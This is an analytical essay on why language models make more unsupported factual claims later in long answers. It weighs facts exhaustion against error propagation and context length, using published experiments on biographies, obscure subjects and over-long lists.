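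If U then rises to 0.8 while K stays the same, the formula gives only 50%. This result follows from the assumption and does not show that a model makes more errors because it has become better at spotting them. A model that rejects more of its false claims accepts fewer claims overall, so the formula gives a lower share of true claims. For a model that judges every claim correctly, K and U are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0, because such a model could have any precision.

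For ChatGPT, the formula's estimates closely matched the human labels across the five parts of the biography, so the share of claims ChatGPT accepted must have fallen about as fast as precision did. This is some evidence that its overall confidence fell along with its accuracy. But the share would also have fallen if the later text contained more errors that ChatGPT could recognise, whatever their cause.

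Tu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages before they wrote. Both models made far fewer unsupported claims, but they still made more of them later in the text. Tu and colleagues suspect error propagation. The passages may also have covered the early topics of a biography better than the later ones, which would have left the models relying on stored knowledge towards the end.

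### Confidence claim by claim

A graded confidence score can pick up changes that a true-or-false judgment misses. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares several such scores on answers from seven open models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The prompts ask about 500 people, a range of general topics, and subjects from real conversations with chatbots. The experimenters divide each answer's claims into five equal parts and average the confidence scores in each part.

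The trend depends on the measure of confidence. The table gives the results for each measure, along with its AUROC, which shows how well it separated supported from unsupported claims in biographies by the three smallest models. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Measure of confidence | From start to end of the answer | AUROC on biographies |
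|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying "True" when shown the claim alone | Falls | 75–76% |
| The same, with the original passage or prompt as context | Falls | 75–78% |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 10 | Falls | 64–71% |
| Share of other sampled answers that support the claim | Lowest in the middle | 82–84% |
| The same, ignoring samples that don't mention the subject of the claim | Lowest in the middle | 64–66% |

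*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also cites earlier work that used token probabilities and found that models instead become more confident over long texts.

Differences in what the methods measure probably explain much of the disagreement. Agreement between samples depends on which facts a model includes as well as on its confidence in them. If a model had complete confidence that an actor won a minor award but mentioned it in only one biography out of ten, the claim would get a low score. The experimenters attribute the higher scores at the beginning and end to general remarks about someone's impact on their field, which recur in almost every sample. Token probabilities can mislead for a different reason, since later text may be easier to predict simply because the names and phrases in it have already appeared.

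The first measure in the table is the most useful for comparing the three explanations. The model sees each claim on its own, so the length of the earlier text and the errors in it cannot influence the judgment. A fall in this measure must therefore come from the claims themselves, as facts exhaustion predicts. However, a false claim that grew out of an earlier error might also look doubtful on its own. Zhao and colleagues mention a finding from work on short questions that models can recognise such errors. Tracking the score for supported claims alone would help to rule out these errors as the cause of a fall.

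All five measures predict errors to some extent, the best of them fairly well. But the AUROC is calculated over the whole set of claims, so it doesn't show that falling confidence accounts for the rise in errors through an answer. Claims about obscure people probably get lower scores and are wrong more often wherever they appear, which would raise the AUROC even if confidence were unrelated to position. A better test would compare early and late claims with the same confidence score. If both were wrong equally often, the model's lower confidence in late claims could explain the rise in errors, but if the late claims were wrong more often, there would have to be another cause.

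A model's internal activations may contain signs of uncertainty that are missing from its answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate, as the model writes, whether each name, date or citation is fabricated. They prompted models for as many specific details as possible and used another model with web search to label the results. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated samples vary.

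The probe shows that information about likely errors is available while the model is writing, but this information may not be about what the model knows. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model could also detect fabrications in another model's text. Such a probe must be responding at least partly to the text itself, perhaps because some kinds of detail are often invented. It might also respond to position, if errors are more common late in the training examples. Researchers would need to check the probe's scores against the model's answers to questions asked separately before using those scores to trace how the model's knowledge runs out.

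Models seldom express uncertainty in their answers. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on about 4,000 requests for a paragraph covering specified facts about a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease. They first asked about each fact separately, five times, and counted it as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then told the models to express uncertainty wherever they were unsure. In the paragraphs, the models did so for only 0.8% to 6% of the unknown facts.

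This result supports the last premise of the facts-exhaustion argument, that a model will guess when it lacks reliable knowledge. Explicitly telling the models to admit uncertainty made little difference. When they did express doubt, it was often about facts they knew. Only 8% of the facts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged in long answers were ones it didn't know, and the highest figure for any model was 58%.

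The same test shows that missing knowledge can't explain every error. Depending on the model, the long answers correctly stated between 79% and 96% of the facts that counted as known. Every model did better when it answered the questions one at a time, but Yang and colleagues had used the same short questions to decide which facts were known, which favours the short answers. Their measures combine facts from all parts of an answer, so they don't show whether doubts or errors become more common towards the end.

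There is little direct evidence that confidence falls over the course of an answer, and such evidence is hard to collect. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by how consistent and how confident a model is, tests only short answers and leaves the claims in long ones to future work. The unsolved problems it names are how to match a claim across samples that reword or reorder it, and how to decide which token probabilities belong to a claim that can be phrased in several ways. Zhao and colleagues say they could not directly examine how GPT-4o uses knowledge internally, so they relied on its output.

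Some newer methods have the model state its own confidence. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has a model reason in atomic claims and state its confidence in each. Either method could produce a curve of confidence by position. But both train the model to report its confidence more accurately, and the training in *LoVeC* can also change what the model writes, so the curve might not describe an ordinary model.

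### Obscure subjects and incomplete evidence

Facts exhaustion also requires a model to keep writing when it knows little. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that models do this, using a collection of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They ranked the subjects by views of their English Wikipedia pages in 2024 and divided each class into three tiers with equal total views. The top tier of rivers includes the Yangtze and the Jordan, and the bottom tier includes the River Yare in England.

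GPT-5 wrote almost as much about obscure rivers as about famous ones, averaging 27.2 claims per answer in the bottom tier and 30.0 in the top, but its precision was 50% in the bottom tier and 74% in the top. These averages imply roughly 14 unsupported claims in an answer about an obscure river and 8 in one about a famous river. The smaller models Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also made nearly as many claims about obscure rivers as about famous ones, but their precision on obscure rivers was only 25% and 27%.

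The size of the gap depends heavily on what evidence the checker has. The table shows GPT-5's precision in English when the checker has only the subject's Wikipedia page and when it also has pages from a Wikipedia search.

| Subject and evidence | Most viewed | Middle tier | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, own page | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Rivers, search added | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| Disasters, own page | 88% | 85% | 63% |
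| Disasters, search added | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Car models, own page | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Car models, search added | 67% | 64% | 59% |

For rivers, the extra pages reduce the gap between the top and bottom tiers from 24 percentage points to 13. Some of this change corrects mistakes by the checker. In one case, it accepted GPT-5's claim that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength only after it received pages that linked to the storm's own page. But most of the change comes from lower scores for famous rivers, and more evidence shouldn't make a true claim less supported. The checker receives only the five highest-ranked paragraphs for each claim, and the added pages may have pushed out better ones, so neither gap reliably measures what GPT-5 knows.

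Missing evidence also affects comparisons of early and late claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 7 were judged unsupported because a page omitted something it should have mentioned if true, such as an actor's part in a film. Such an omission is often a good reason to reject a claim about a famous film, but a much weaker reason to reject one about a minor award.

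River lengths can be tested without relying on the checker or mixing types of claim. Braslavski and colleagues extracted the length from each answer and compared it with the figure in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) rose from 51 km in the most popular tier to 99 km in the least popular, even though less popular rivers are generally shorter. Llama's rose from 84 km to 223 km. Wikidata contains mistakes too, but these results make it hard to attribute the whole effect of popularity to missing evidence.

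GPT-5 may also have left out some of the lengths it didn't know. The extraction program found a usable length in 420 of its answers about bottom-tier rivers, compared with 507 of Qwen's. In the top tier, the numbers were almost equal (76 and 78). If so, GPT-5 guessed less freely than the smaller models, but it still guessed often enough that half its claims about obscure rivers were unsupported.

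Braslavski and colleagues average precision over whole answers, so their results show that models know less about obscure subjects but not where in the answers the errors occur. They have released their data, so it would be fairly easy to sort the claims in each tier by their position in the answer and test whether precision starts to fall earlier for the River Yare than for the Yangtze.

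## The controlled experiments on length, context and topic

In ordinary answers, length varies with the subject and with how much the model knows about it. Zhao and colleagues separated length from these factors by setting it in the prompt. Their paper, published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025, named the facts-exhaustion hypothesis and tested it against the two rival explanations, mostly using biographies written by GPT-4o.

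### Setting the length

The length experiment used the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study and 140 subjects that are not people, such as the Palace of Versailles, the Crab Nebula and the Hendra virus. GPT-4o wrote five texts about each, of around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. The prompts for each subject differed only in the length requested. Every prompt also asked for a text that was "comprehensive and detailed" and contained nothing inaccurate. These two instructions conflict once a model runs short of facts.

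BAFE, the checker that combines Wikipedia with a Google search, then scored the answers. For biographies, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5% in biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects. Facts exhaustion predicts a smaller increase for well-documented subjects, and most of the 140 are probably better documented than a minor judge. But error propagation predicts the same, because these answers contain fewer early errors that could cause later ones. Unsupported claims also became about 1.7 times as common in biographies and 1.6 times as common for the other subjects, so the two sets look more alike in relative terms.

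Zhao and colleagues report only the average across all the biographies, though comparing well-known with obscure people would have been more informative.

### How accurate are the added claims?

Zhao and colleagues do not report the precision of the added claims, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The calculation below, which is not theirs, assumes that a longer biography contains every claim in the shorter one and that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words.

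Under these assumptions, the precision of the claims added between 100 and 200 words is

(200 × 92.2 − 100 × 94.5) / 100 = 89.9%,

and between 200 and 500 words it is

(500 × 90.5 − 200 × 92.2) / 300 = 89.4%.

For the other subjects, the claims added between 100 and 500 words come out at 96.6%.

The second assumption has some support from a different task. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of answers written from politically framed sources, found that every model it tested produced 20 to 24 atomic claims per 100 words. Those answers were short, though, and a 500-word biography may contain more padding. If it contained four times as many claims as the 100-word version instead of five, the estimate for the last 300 words would drop only from 89.4% to 88.8%.

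The first assumption is more doubtful, because GPT-4o wrote a new biography for each length. The 100-word text on Nisar Ahmad Kakru mentions that he was acting Chief Justice in Jammu and Kashmir, but the 200-word and 300-word texts leave this out. They also misdate his later promotion, which the 100-word text dates correctly. When a longer answer gets something wrong that the shorter one had right, the calculation counts the error against the added claims. The true precision of the added claims may therefore be somewhat higher than 89.9%, and part of the length effect may come from facts that GPT-4o could state correctly at another length.

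At 22 claims per 100 words, a 100-word biography has about 22 claims, one of them unsupported, and a 500-word biography has about 110, ten of them unsupported. The longer version adds nearly 80 supported claims and about nine unsupported ones.

The two estimates, 89.9% and 89.4%, are almost equal, and this bears on which version of facts exhaustion is right. Suppose that each claim were slightly less reliable than the one before, so that precision fell in a straight line. Going from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, it would pass through 93.5% at 200. Suppose instead that everything beyond the first 100 words' worth of claims were equally reliable, at 89.5%. Precision would then be 92.0% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. The measured value at 200 words was 92.2%, much closer to the second pattern. (A single value can't rule out other curves, such as one that drops quickly and then goes on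 falling slowly.)

The precision of individual sentences follows a similar pattern, with most of the drop between the first and second sentences. Both sets of figures fit a language model that knows a few facts very well and is about equally reliable on the rest. A gradual decline from claim to claim fits them less well.

However, the well-known facts need not all come at the beginning of a long answer. A 100-word biography contains facts selected from the whole life, so it differs from the first 100 words of a longer one. Kakru's term as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court is in the third sentence of the shortest biography. In the 500-word version it comes about 200 words in, after his schooling and his years as an advocate, and GPT-4o still gave the right dates. So the short answers may be more accurate because they contain the most important facts, wherever a longer text would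 put them.

"Exhaustion" is also a strong word for what happens at these lengths. Nine in ten of the added claims had support, so GPT-4o had hardly run out of material on these people by 500 words. It seems to have moved from its most reliable facts to a larger set of fairly reliable ones, probably with some safe generalities mixed in.

### Lengthening the text before the answer

To test the long-context explanation, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early or personal life and varied in length. The second covered the person's career, always in about 200 words, and was the only part they scored. If preceding text lowers accuracy, the career section should become less accurate as the first section gets longer.

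The precision of the career section barely changed with the amount of text before it. With early life first, precision averaged 92.50% over three runs after about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. With personal life first, it averaged 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450. Precision in the length experiment fell by four points over a similar range, so the amount of preceding text can explain very little of that fall. The result does not extend to answers of several thousand words, where an effect too small to see here could build up.

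The experiment also tests error propagation, although Zhao and colleagues do not use it that way. A longer first section contains more false statements. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on early life or personal life in the topic experiment described below, the combined precision for the two topics was 82.5%. At 22 claims per 100 words, a 400-word first section would contain about fifteen unsupported claims, compared with perhaps three in a 100-word section. The career section was equally accurate after either length. This is fairly good evidence that errors about someone's childhood or marriage do not spread to the account of their career, though they could still cause further errors about those same topics.

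Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy fell with their five-question prompts, but this may have a separate cause. They suggest that several requests in one prompt impose a cumulative load on the model, a load that would depend on the number of requests rather than the amount of text. Their models were also small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and might not do as well as GPT-4o on the career section.

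### Do unsupported claims come in runs?

Zhao and colleagues tested error propagation directly in two ways. The first was statistical. They let GPT-4o write biographies at its customary length and turned each one into a series of zeros and ones, with 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether claims a certain distance apart tend to have the same label:

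rₖ = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)².

Here xₜ is the label of claim t, x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in the answer, and k is the distance between the two claims in a pair. The numerator sums over every pair of claims k places apart, and the denominator sums over every claim. In an answer with ten claims, two of them unsupported, r₁ is 0.35 if the unsupported claims are the sixth and seventh, and about −0.28 if they are the third and eighth.

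The autocorrelation, averaged over the biographies, was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims. It was close to zero and not statistically significant at every greater distance, up to eight claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 0.10 for neighbouring claims) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.18) showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that error propagation exists but is weak and short-lived.

The effect does seem "short-lived", but whether it is "weak" depends on how one reads the number. When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.1 is a large change in risk. If 9% of claims are unsupported overall, it means about 18% are unsupported after an unsupported claim and about 8% after a supported one. The ratio of those two rates is larger than the 1.08 to 1.71 that Chakrabarti later presented as evidence for propagation. Some of the correlation must come from how a checker splits sentences. If a biography invents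 a film role, the checker may produce one claim about the film and another about the character, and both will be unsupported. Still, an effect that disappears after one claim can't produce a decline over hundreds of words.

The near-zero autocorrelations at greater distances rule out a severe snowball effect, but a milder one could go unnoticed. If a 60-claim answer were wholly accurate in its first half and only 30% accurate in its second, the autocorrelation would be about 0.5 for neighbouring claims and still about 0.3 at a distance of eight. Suppose instead that every claim has a 5% chance of being false until the first false one appears, and a 15% chance after that. Error propagation alone would then lower precision from about 91% in a 20-claim answer to 87% in a 100-claim answer, roughly the size of the effect that Zhao and colleagues measured. But in 60-claim answers the autocorrelation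 at a distance of two claims would, by a rough calculation, average only about 0.01, and 183 biographies are too few to distinguish that from zero.

The formula is poor at detecting such an effect because it subtracts each answer's own average. When the first error comes early, nearly all of the answer has the higher error rate, so the average is close to that rate and subtracting it removes most of the effect.

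### Falsifying the first sentence

In the second test of propagation, Zhao and colleagues had a model insert a false detail into the first sentence of each biography, then asked GPT-4o to complete the biography without changing that sentence. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. For comparison, GPT-4o also completed each biography from the original sentence.

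| First sentence | Precision of the first sentence | Precision of the second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false detail made almost no difference to what followed. The second sentence was half a percentage point less accurate, and the rest of the biography was slightly more accurate. Neither difference means much. If a second sentence contains four or five claims, each condition has only about 800 second-sentence claims, so a gap of two or three points could arise by chance.

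A bigger problem is that the inserted errors were too minor to test the explanation properly. The prompt specified a small error, such as a different place or date, that would leave the main point of the biography intact. Hardly anything in an account of Ford's films depends on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943. There were also few inserted errors. Precision in the first sentence fell by 14 points, which is less than one extra false claim per biography if the sentence holds five claims.

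In one of the published examples, GPT-4o ignored the false detail. The original opening described the radio host Mike Trivisonno as based in Cleveland, and the falsified one moved him to Cincinnati. In the next sentence, GPT-4o placed his show on a Cleveland station, and it ended by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. The new version also left out his date of birth, which the original had got wrong, so the falsified opening removed an error. Zhao and colleagues think such omissions may explain the slightly higher precision. The text after the first sentence averaged 58.6 claims with a falsified opening and 60.4 with the original.

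An error is much more likely to propagate when later statements depend on it, as in the answers that Sadi and colleagues selected. A stronger version of the biography experiment would falsify something that the rest of the text depends on, such as the person's profession or the work that made them famous. The existing version shows only that a small error at the start does not lower GPT-4o's accuracy throughout the text.

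### One topic or two

Zhao and colleagues tested facts exhaustion by comparing 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two. They used three topics (early life, personal life and career), which make three pairs.

For each pair of topics, such as early life and career, GPT-4o wrote four texts of about 400 words per person. Two covered one topic each, and the other two covered both topics in 200 words each, in opposite orders. Zhao and colleagues then pooled the claims from the two single-topic texts and compared them with those from the two mixed texts. Each pool therefore covered about 400 words on each topic, and all the texts were about the same length.

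The mixed texts were more accurate for all three pairs, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. The table shows the pairs with the smallest and largest gains. Its last column, which is not in the paper, applies the earlier calculation to each topic, assuming that the 400-word text contains the claims in the 200-word one.

| Topics | One topic in 400 words | Two topics in 200 words each | Implied precision of the second 200 words on a topic |
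|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% | 83.8% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% | 79.6% |

This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the design rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. Total length is equal, so the amount of preceding text can't explain the gain. Each topic contributes equally to both pools, so differences in topic difficulty can't explain it either. That second control was necessary because the topics differ more from one another than the two conditions do. If 200 words on someone's career are about 92.5% accurate, as in the context experiment, then the 88.27% for early life and career combined implies only about 84% for early life. A test that only switched from career to early life halfway through a text would have found lower precision after the switch.

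Switching topics avoided about a sixth of the unsupported claims. The difference between the first 200 words on a topic and the next 200 seems larger, at four to six points, judging by the implied figures in the last column. Those figures are also well below the 89–90% estimated for the claims added to a general biography. Part of that gap must come from the topics themselves, since general biographies probably give more space to careers than to childhoods. But a general biography also covers several topics, and a model writing a longer one can say a little more about each. This would help explain why going from 100 to 500 words lowers the share of supported claims by only four points.

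The gain is probably not due to chance, because each pool contains tens of thousands of claims and the gain appears in all three pairs. However, Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and the pairs are not independent. Each topic appears in two of them, and GPT-4o always picked the most probable token, so it would have written much the same single-topic text for both.

Error propagation within a topic could produce the same gain, since a 400-word text on early life has twice as much room as a 200-word one for one false detail to lead to another. Neither of the direct tests of propagation rules this out, because the autocorrelation could miss a mild effect and the falsified sentences contained errors with few consequences. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replacing the first 200 words on a topic with verified text covering the same facts. If the next 200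 words were still less accurate, earlier errors could not be the reason.

### Harder to know or harder to check

Every result so far assumes that BAFE checks claims from short and long texts equally well. It disagreed with human annotators on almost 11% of claims, while the differences in these experiments are only two to four points. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the true claims in 100-word biographies and 6% in 500-word ones, the measured precision would fall by about four points even if the real precision stayed the same.

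Nobody knows whether this happened. Zhao and colleagues compared BAFE with annotators on 18 biographies by three models, but did not break the results down by length or position. The risk is greatest in the topic experiment. A Wikipedia article on a little-known actor may list his films but include almost nothing about his childhood, and a model's second 200 words about that childhood will contain details that few web pages mention. Having annotators check a few hundred claims from each condition would do much to settle the question.

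Padding can also lower measured precision. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that BAFE treats every statement as verifiable. They dropped the step in which SAFE, the checker based on repeated Google searches, discards irrelevant claims, because it sometimes removed relevant ones. A vague remark for which BAFE finds no support therefore lowers precision as much as an invented date. Their sample text on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan says that he "was exposed to the entertainment industry from a young age", which reads like an inference from his upbringing in Southern California.

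Even human annotators disagree about such statements. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 claims on which their three annotators had split. They attributed 26% of the disagreements to subjective or ambiguous wording and 35% to how strictly an annotator judged. One disputed claim was that the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen "has showcased his appeal in the fashion industry". If longer texts contain more vague praise like this, it accounts for part of the length effect. That would still be a sign that GPT-4o was short of facts, but it would weaken the claim that the model makes up specific facts to fill the space.

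### What the experiments leave open

Zhao and colleagues arrive at facts exhaustion partly by elimination. They name three possible causes, find little sign of two, and show that the topic experiment fits the third. Other causes are possible. For example, claims in longer texts tend to be more precise as well as more numerous, and a precise claim is easier to get wrong. GPT-4o misdated Kakru's appointment to the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir only when it gave a full date. Missing knowledge of the day, which one could call exhaustion, doesn't explain why the full date also had the wrong year.

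The experiments also don't measure confidence, although the hypothesis is about confidence. Zhao and colleagues could have estimated it by asking about each claim several times in fresh conversations. If the answers were less consistent for claims that appear only at 400 or 500 words than for those already present at 100, the case for facts exhaustion would be much stronger.

Instead they compare individual texts, and their main example is poor. In the 100-word biography, Kakru "later became the acting Chief Justice". In the 200-word biography, he became Chief Justice in 2009, which is false, and they treat this as a speculative addition. But the two statements concern different courts, and the 100-word biography also includes the promotion that the 200-word one gets wrong, with the correct date.

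The experiments on length, context and topic tested only GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because it follows length instructions well, and they warn that the design may not suit models that follow them less reliably. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication on another model. The main challenge comes from Chakrabarti, who reports that intervening after the first false claim removed 35% to 74% of later unsupported claims in smaller open models. However, Chakrabarti does not discuss the topic experiment.

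A small experiment suggests that length can matter even when a model doesn't have to rely on its memory. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had one model answer 50 questions from the same retrieved passages under three instructions: to reply in one short sentence, to reply from the context, or to reply in detail with supporting facts. Length had a large effect on faithfulness, which is how well the passages support the answer, and shorter answers scored higher. A shortage of stored knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the model had the same passages each time. But passages can also run out of relevant facts, and a model told to add supporting facts may then turn to its memory. Even a true detail from memory counts as unfaithful if the passages don't support it. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with detailed answers scoring 0.82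 and one-sentence answers 0.71.

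## Lists that ask for more items than the model knows

Nobody knows how many facts GPT-4o could state about Nisar Ahmad Kakru, or where in a biography of him it would run out. A list question avoids this problem when the number of right answers is known. The Olympic rings have five colours (blue, yellow, black, green and red), so a model asked for 25 of their colours can give at most five right answers. After naming those, it can only stop, repeat itself or make a mistake.

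Lists also avoid two difficulties with biographies. The checker has a complete set of answers, and all the entries are of the same kind.

A falling accuracy curve is even weaker evidence here than in a biography. A model that fills all 25 places with ring colours can't have more than five distinct correct entries, so its accuracy has to fall as the list gets longer. A list can still test the second and fourth premises of the facts-exhaustion argument, by showing whether the model gives its correct answers first and whether it stops when it has no more.

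### Ninety-five questions with too few answers

The main experiment of this kind is in *From Loops to Oops*, where Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues tested models on 95 list questions. They chose the questions from nearly 300 candidates, some suggested by ChatGPT. Each question had to have a complete set of answers, one common name for each answer, and at least a few answers that any graduate student could give. No question had more than 15 answers, though the paper's appendix puts the limit at 10.

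Each prompt opened a numbered list with a line such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1. The model continued the list, always picking the most probable next token. A program labelled each entry correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared, and a repetition every time after that. When Ivgi and colleagues checked samples by hand, the labels and the detected end of the list were right more than 95% of the time.

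The models came from four open families: Pythia (eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters), OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Most tests used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model given the start of a 25-item list tends to produce something that looks like a 25-item list.

### Right answers first, then wrong ones, then repetitions

In almost every list, whatever the question, the models gave correct answers first, then wrong ones, and then repeated themselves. For example, the paper prints in full a list of "25 planets" in the solar system. The model named the eight planets in order from the Sun, continued with Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the other twelve places by repeating the last four of those names.

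Astronomers once counted all five wrong entries as planets, so the model had moved from right answers to near misses rather than to invented names. Its earlier mistakes may also have influenced the later ones, since Ceres is the largest asteroid and the next three names are asteroids too. But error propagation can explain only which wrong names the model chose, because any new name had to be wrong once all eight planets were on the list.

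To test whether the order could be due to chance, Ivgi and colleagues gave each entry a number, f: 3 for correct, 2 for hallucinated and 1 for a repetition. They then calculated a score for each list of n entries:

Score = (number of neighbouring pairs with fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ) / (n − 1).

The inequality seems to be printed backwards. It counts neighbouring pairs in which the label rises or stays level, but the order they describe runs from 3 down to 1. With the sign reversed, the planets list scores a perfect 1, because the label doesn't rise in any of its 24 pairs. As printed, the formula gives 22/24, or 0.92, because the label falls in two of them.

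The researchers compared the real scores with the average score of 1,000 random reorderings of each list, using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. They ran the test for 14 models on two sets of questions, then repeated it on one set with random sampling. Every p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

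The test says less about direction than it seems to. Most neighbouring entries in these lists have the same label, and such pairs count whichever way the inequality points. If we shuffle the labels of the planets list at random, the expected score is about 0.67. If we reverse the list, so that repetitions come first and correct answers last, the corrected formula still gives 0.92. A high score therefore mainly shows that entries of the same kind come in blocks. (Ivgi and colleagues add that the test statistic was always positive, but this statistic can't be negative.)

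Part of the order is also guaranteed, because a repetition has to come after the entry it repeats. If the reorderings kept the original labels, they included sequences that no real list could have, which would make the real lists look more orderly by comparison. The charts that show every list as a row of coloured cells, with the correct answers mostly on the left, are better evidence for the direction of the order.

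### What a model does instead of stopping

Whether a model repeated itself or made up answers depended on its size and training. Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers than smaller ones, but also more wrong ones and fewer repetitions. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself after training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, and with more training it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Versions of the models trained to follow instructions generally went further in the same direction.

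This matters for the fourth premise, that a model guesses when its facts run out. A weak model that repeats true statements may lose little precision, because a checker can count each repetition as supported. A stronger model knows more, but it is more likely to add something false once it has used up what it knows.

Asking for 25 items had pushed the models to keep listing, so Ivgi and colleagues also tried prompts without a number, such as "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:", which let the model stop after five. The models still went well past the last right answer. Smaller Pythia models averaged 16.4 repetitions and 2.9 wrong answers per list, while larger ones averaged 9.7 repetitions and 6.2 wrong answers. These figures compare models of different sizes under the new prompt, so they don't show how much the number itself had mattered.

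Showing the models how to stop had mixed results. Ivgi and colleagues began the prompt with three short lists, each introduced as having 25 items but ending when the answers ran out. The first list stopped after the two moons of Mars, and a new list followed. Pythia and OLMo models hardly changed and still gave more than seven wrong answers per list on average. Llama 2 models, and especially Llama 3 models, moved on to another topic much more often, in some cases leaving about 20 of the 25 places empty on average.

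For the instruction-following models, Ivgi and colleagues added a request to list only facts the model was sure of and to stop when it could recall no more. Nearly all of these models gave more wrong answers with this request than without it. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that the models were confident of their wrong answers. Another possible explanation is that the prompt told them to "complete" a list that still appeared to call for 25 items, and that this affected their answers more than the request to stop.

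The main exception was the instruction-following version of Llama 3 70B, which often ended its list early or changed the subject without any special prompt. It gave fewer wrong answers and repetitions, but also fewer correct answers, so it was not just stopping when its knowledge ran out. The share of wrong answers among the entries it gave hardly changed.

In another variant, Ivgi and colleagues took 100 questions from an existing set and replaced the people in them with made-up ones, so there were no right answers. One question asked for 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura. The Pythia models never declined to answer. Made-up titles filled about 15% of the places in lists from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% in lists from larger models, which repeated themselves less.

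The result may still apply to obscure real people, even though a model writing a real biography starts with some knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026), a set of questions about things that don't exist, reports that models treat such things much as they treat rare real ones. If so, a model asked about a minor judge may, after using the little it knows, behave rather as it would if asked about Haru Tanemura.

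Some of the repetition came from the rule of always picking the most probable token. Chatbots usually choose at random among several likely tokens instead, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely ones. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature of the largest Pythia model, it repeated itself less but gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones. They suggest that a correct answer whose first token has a probability of 0.51 always appears under that rule but may be missed under random sampling. Chatbot users would therefore probably see fewer loops and more plausible false entries than these experiments produced.

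### How far a list resembles a biography

The experiments support two parts of the facts-exhaustion argument for these models, which gave right answers before wrong ones and seldom stopped when the right answers ran out. But the results don't show that the models ranked their answers by confidence, because Ivgi and colleagues didn't measure confidence for each entry. The planets, for example, appear in order from the Sun, as they do in most books. A model could recite a familiar list to its end and then add similar items, without favoring the answers it was surest of.

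Lists also differ from biographies in how many correct answers remain. Any planet a model adds after the eighth is wrong, but a 100-word biography may leave out hundreds of true facts, and a model that is unsure of them can still be right. By the estimate given earlier, roughly nine in ten of the claims added beyond 100 words in Zhao and colleagues' biographies had support. Lists therefore show what happens when knowledge runs out completely, a much more extreme situation than GPT-4o's at 500 words.

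Ivgi and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies. Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky begins mostly with facts, such as her part in the *Fast and Furious* films and her marriage to Chris Hemsworth. It then gives her false parents and two brothers, returns to her films in slightly different words, and ends in a loop. The stages overlap more than in the lists, since a false claim about a Netflix series comes before her correct date of birth.

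They also measured how repetitive the biographies were by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens usually score between 0.7 and 0.8. The weaker models' biographies of little-known people fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Instruction-following models of 2026 seldom write such repetitive text, so this part of the pattern is probably mostly of historical interest.

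### Do newer models run out?

No one seems to have repeated the 25-item test on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies cover parts of it, including whether such models still know too little to complete an ordinary list.

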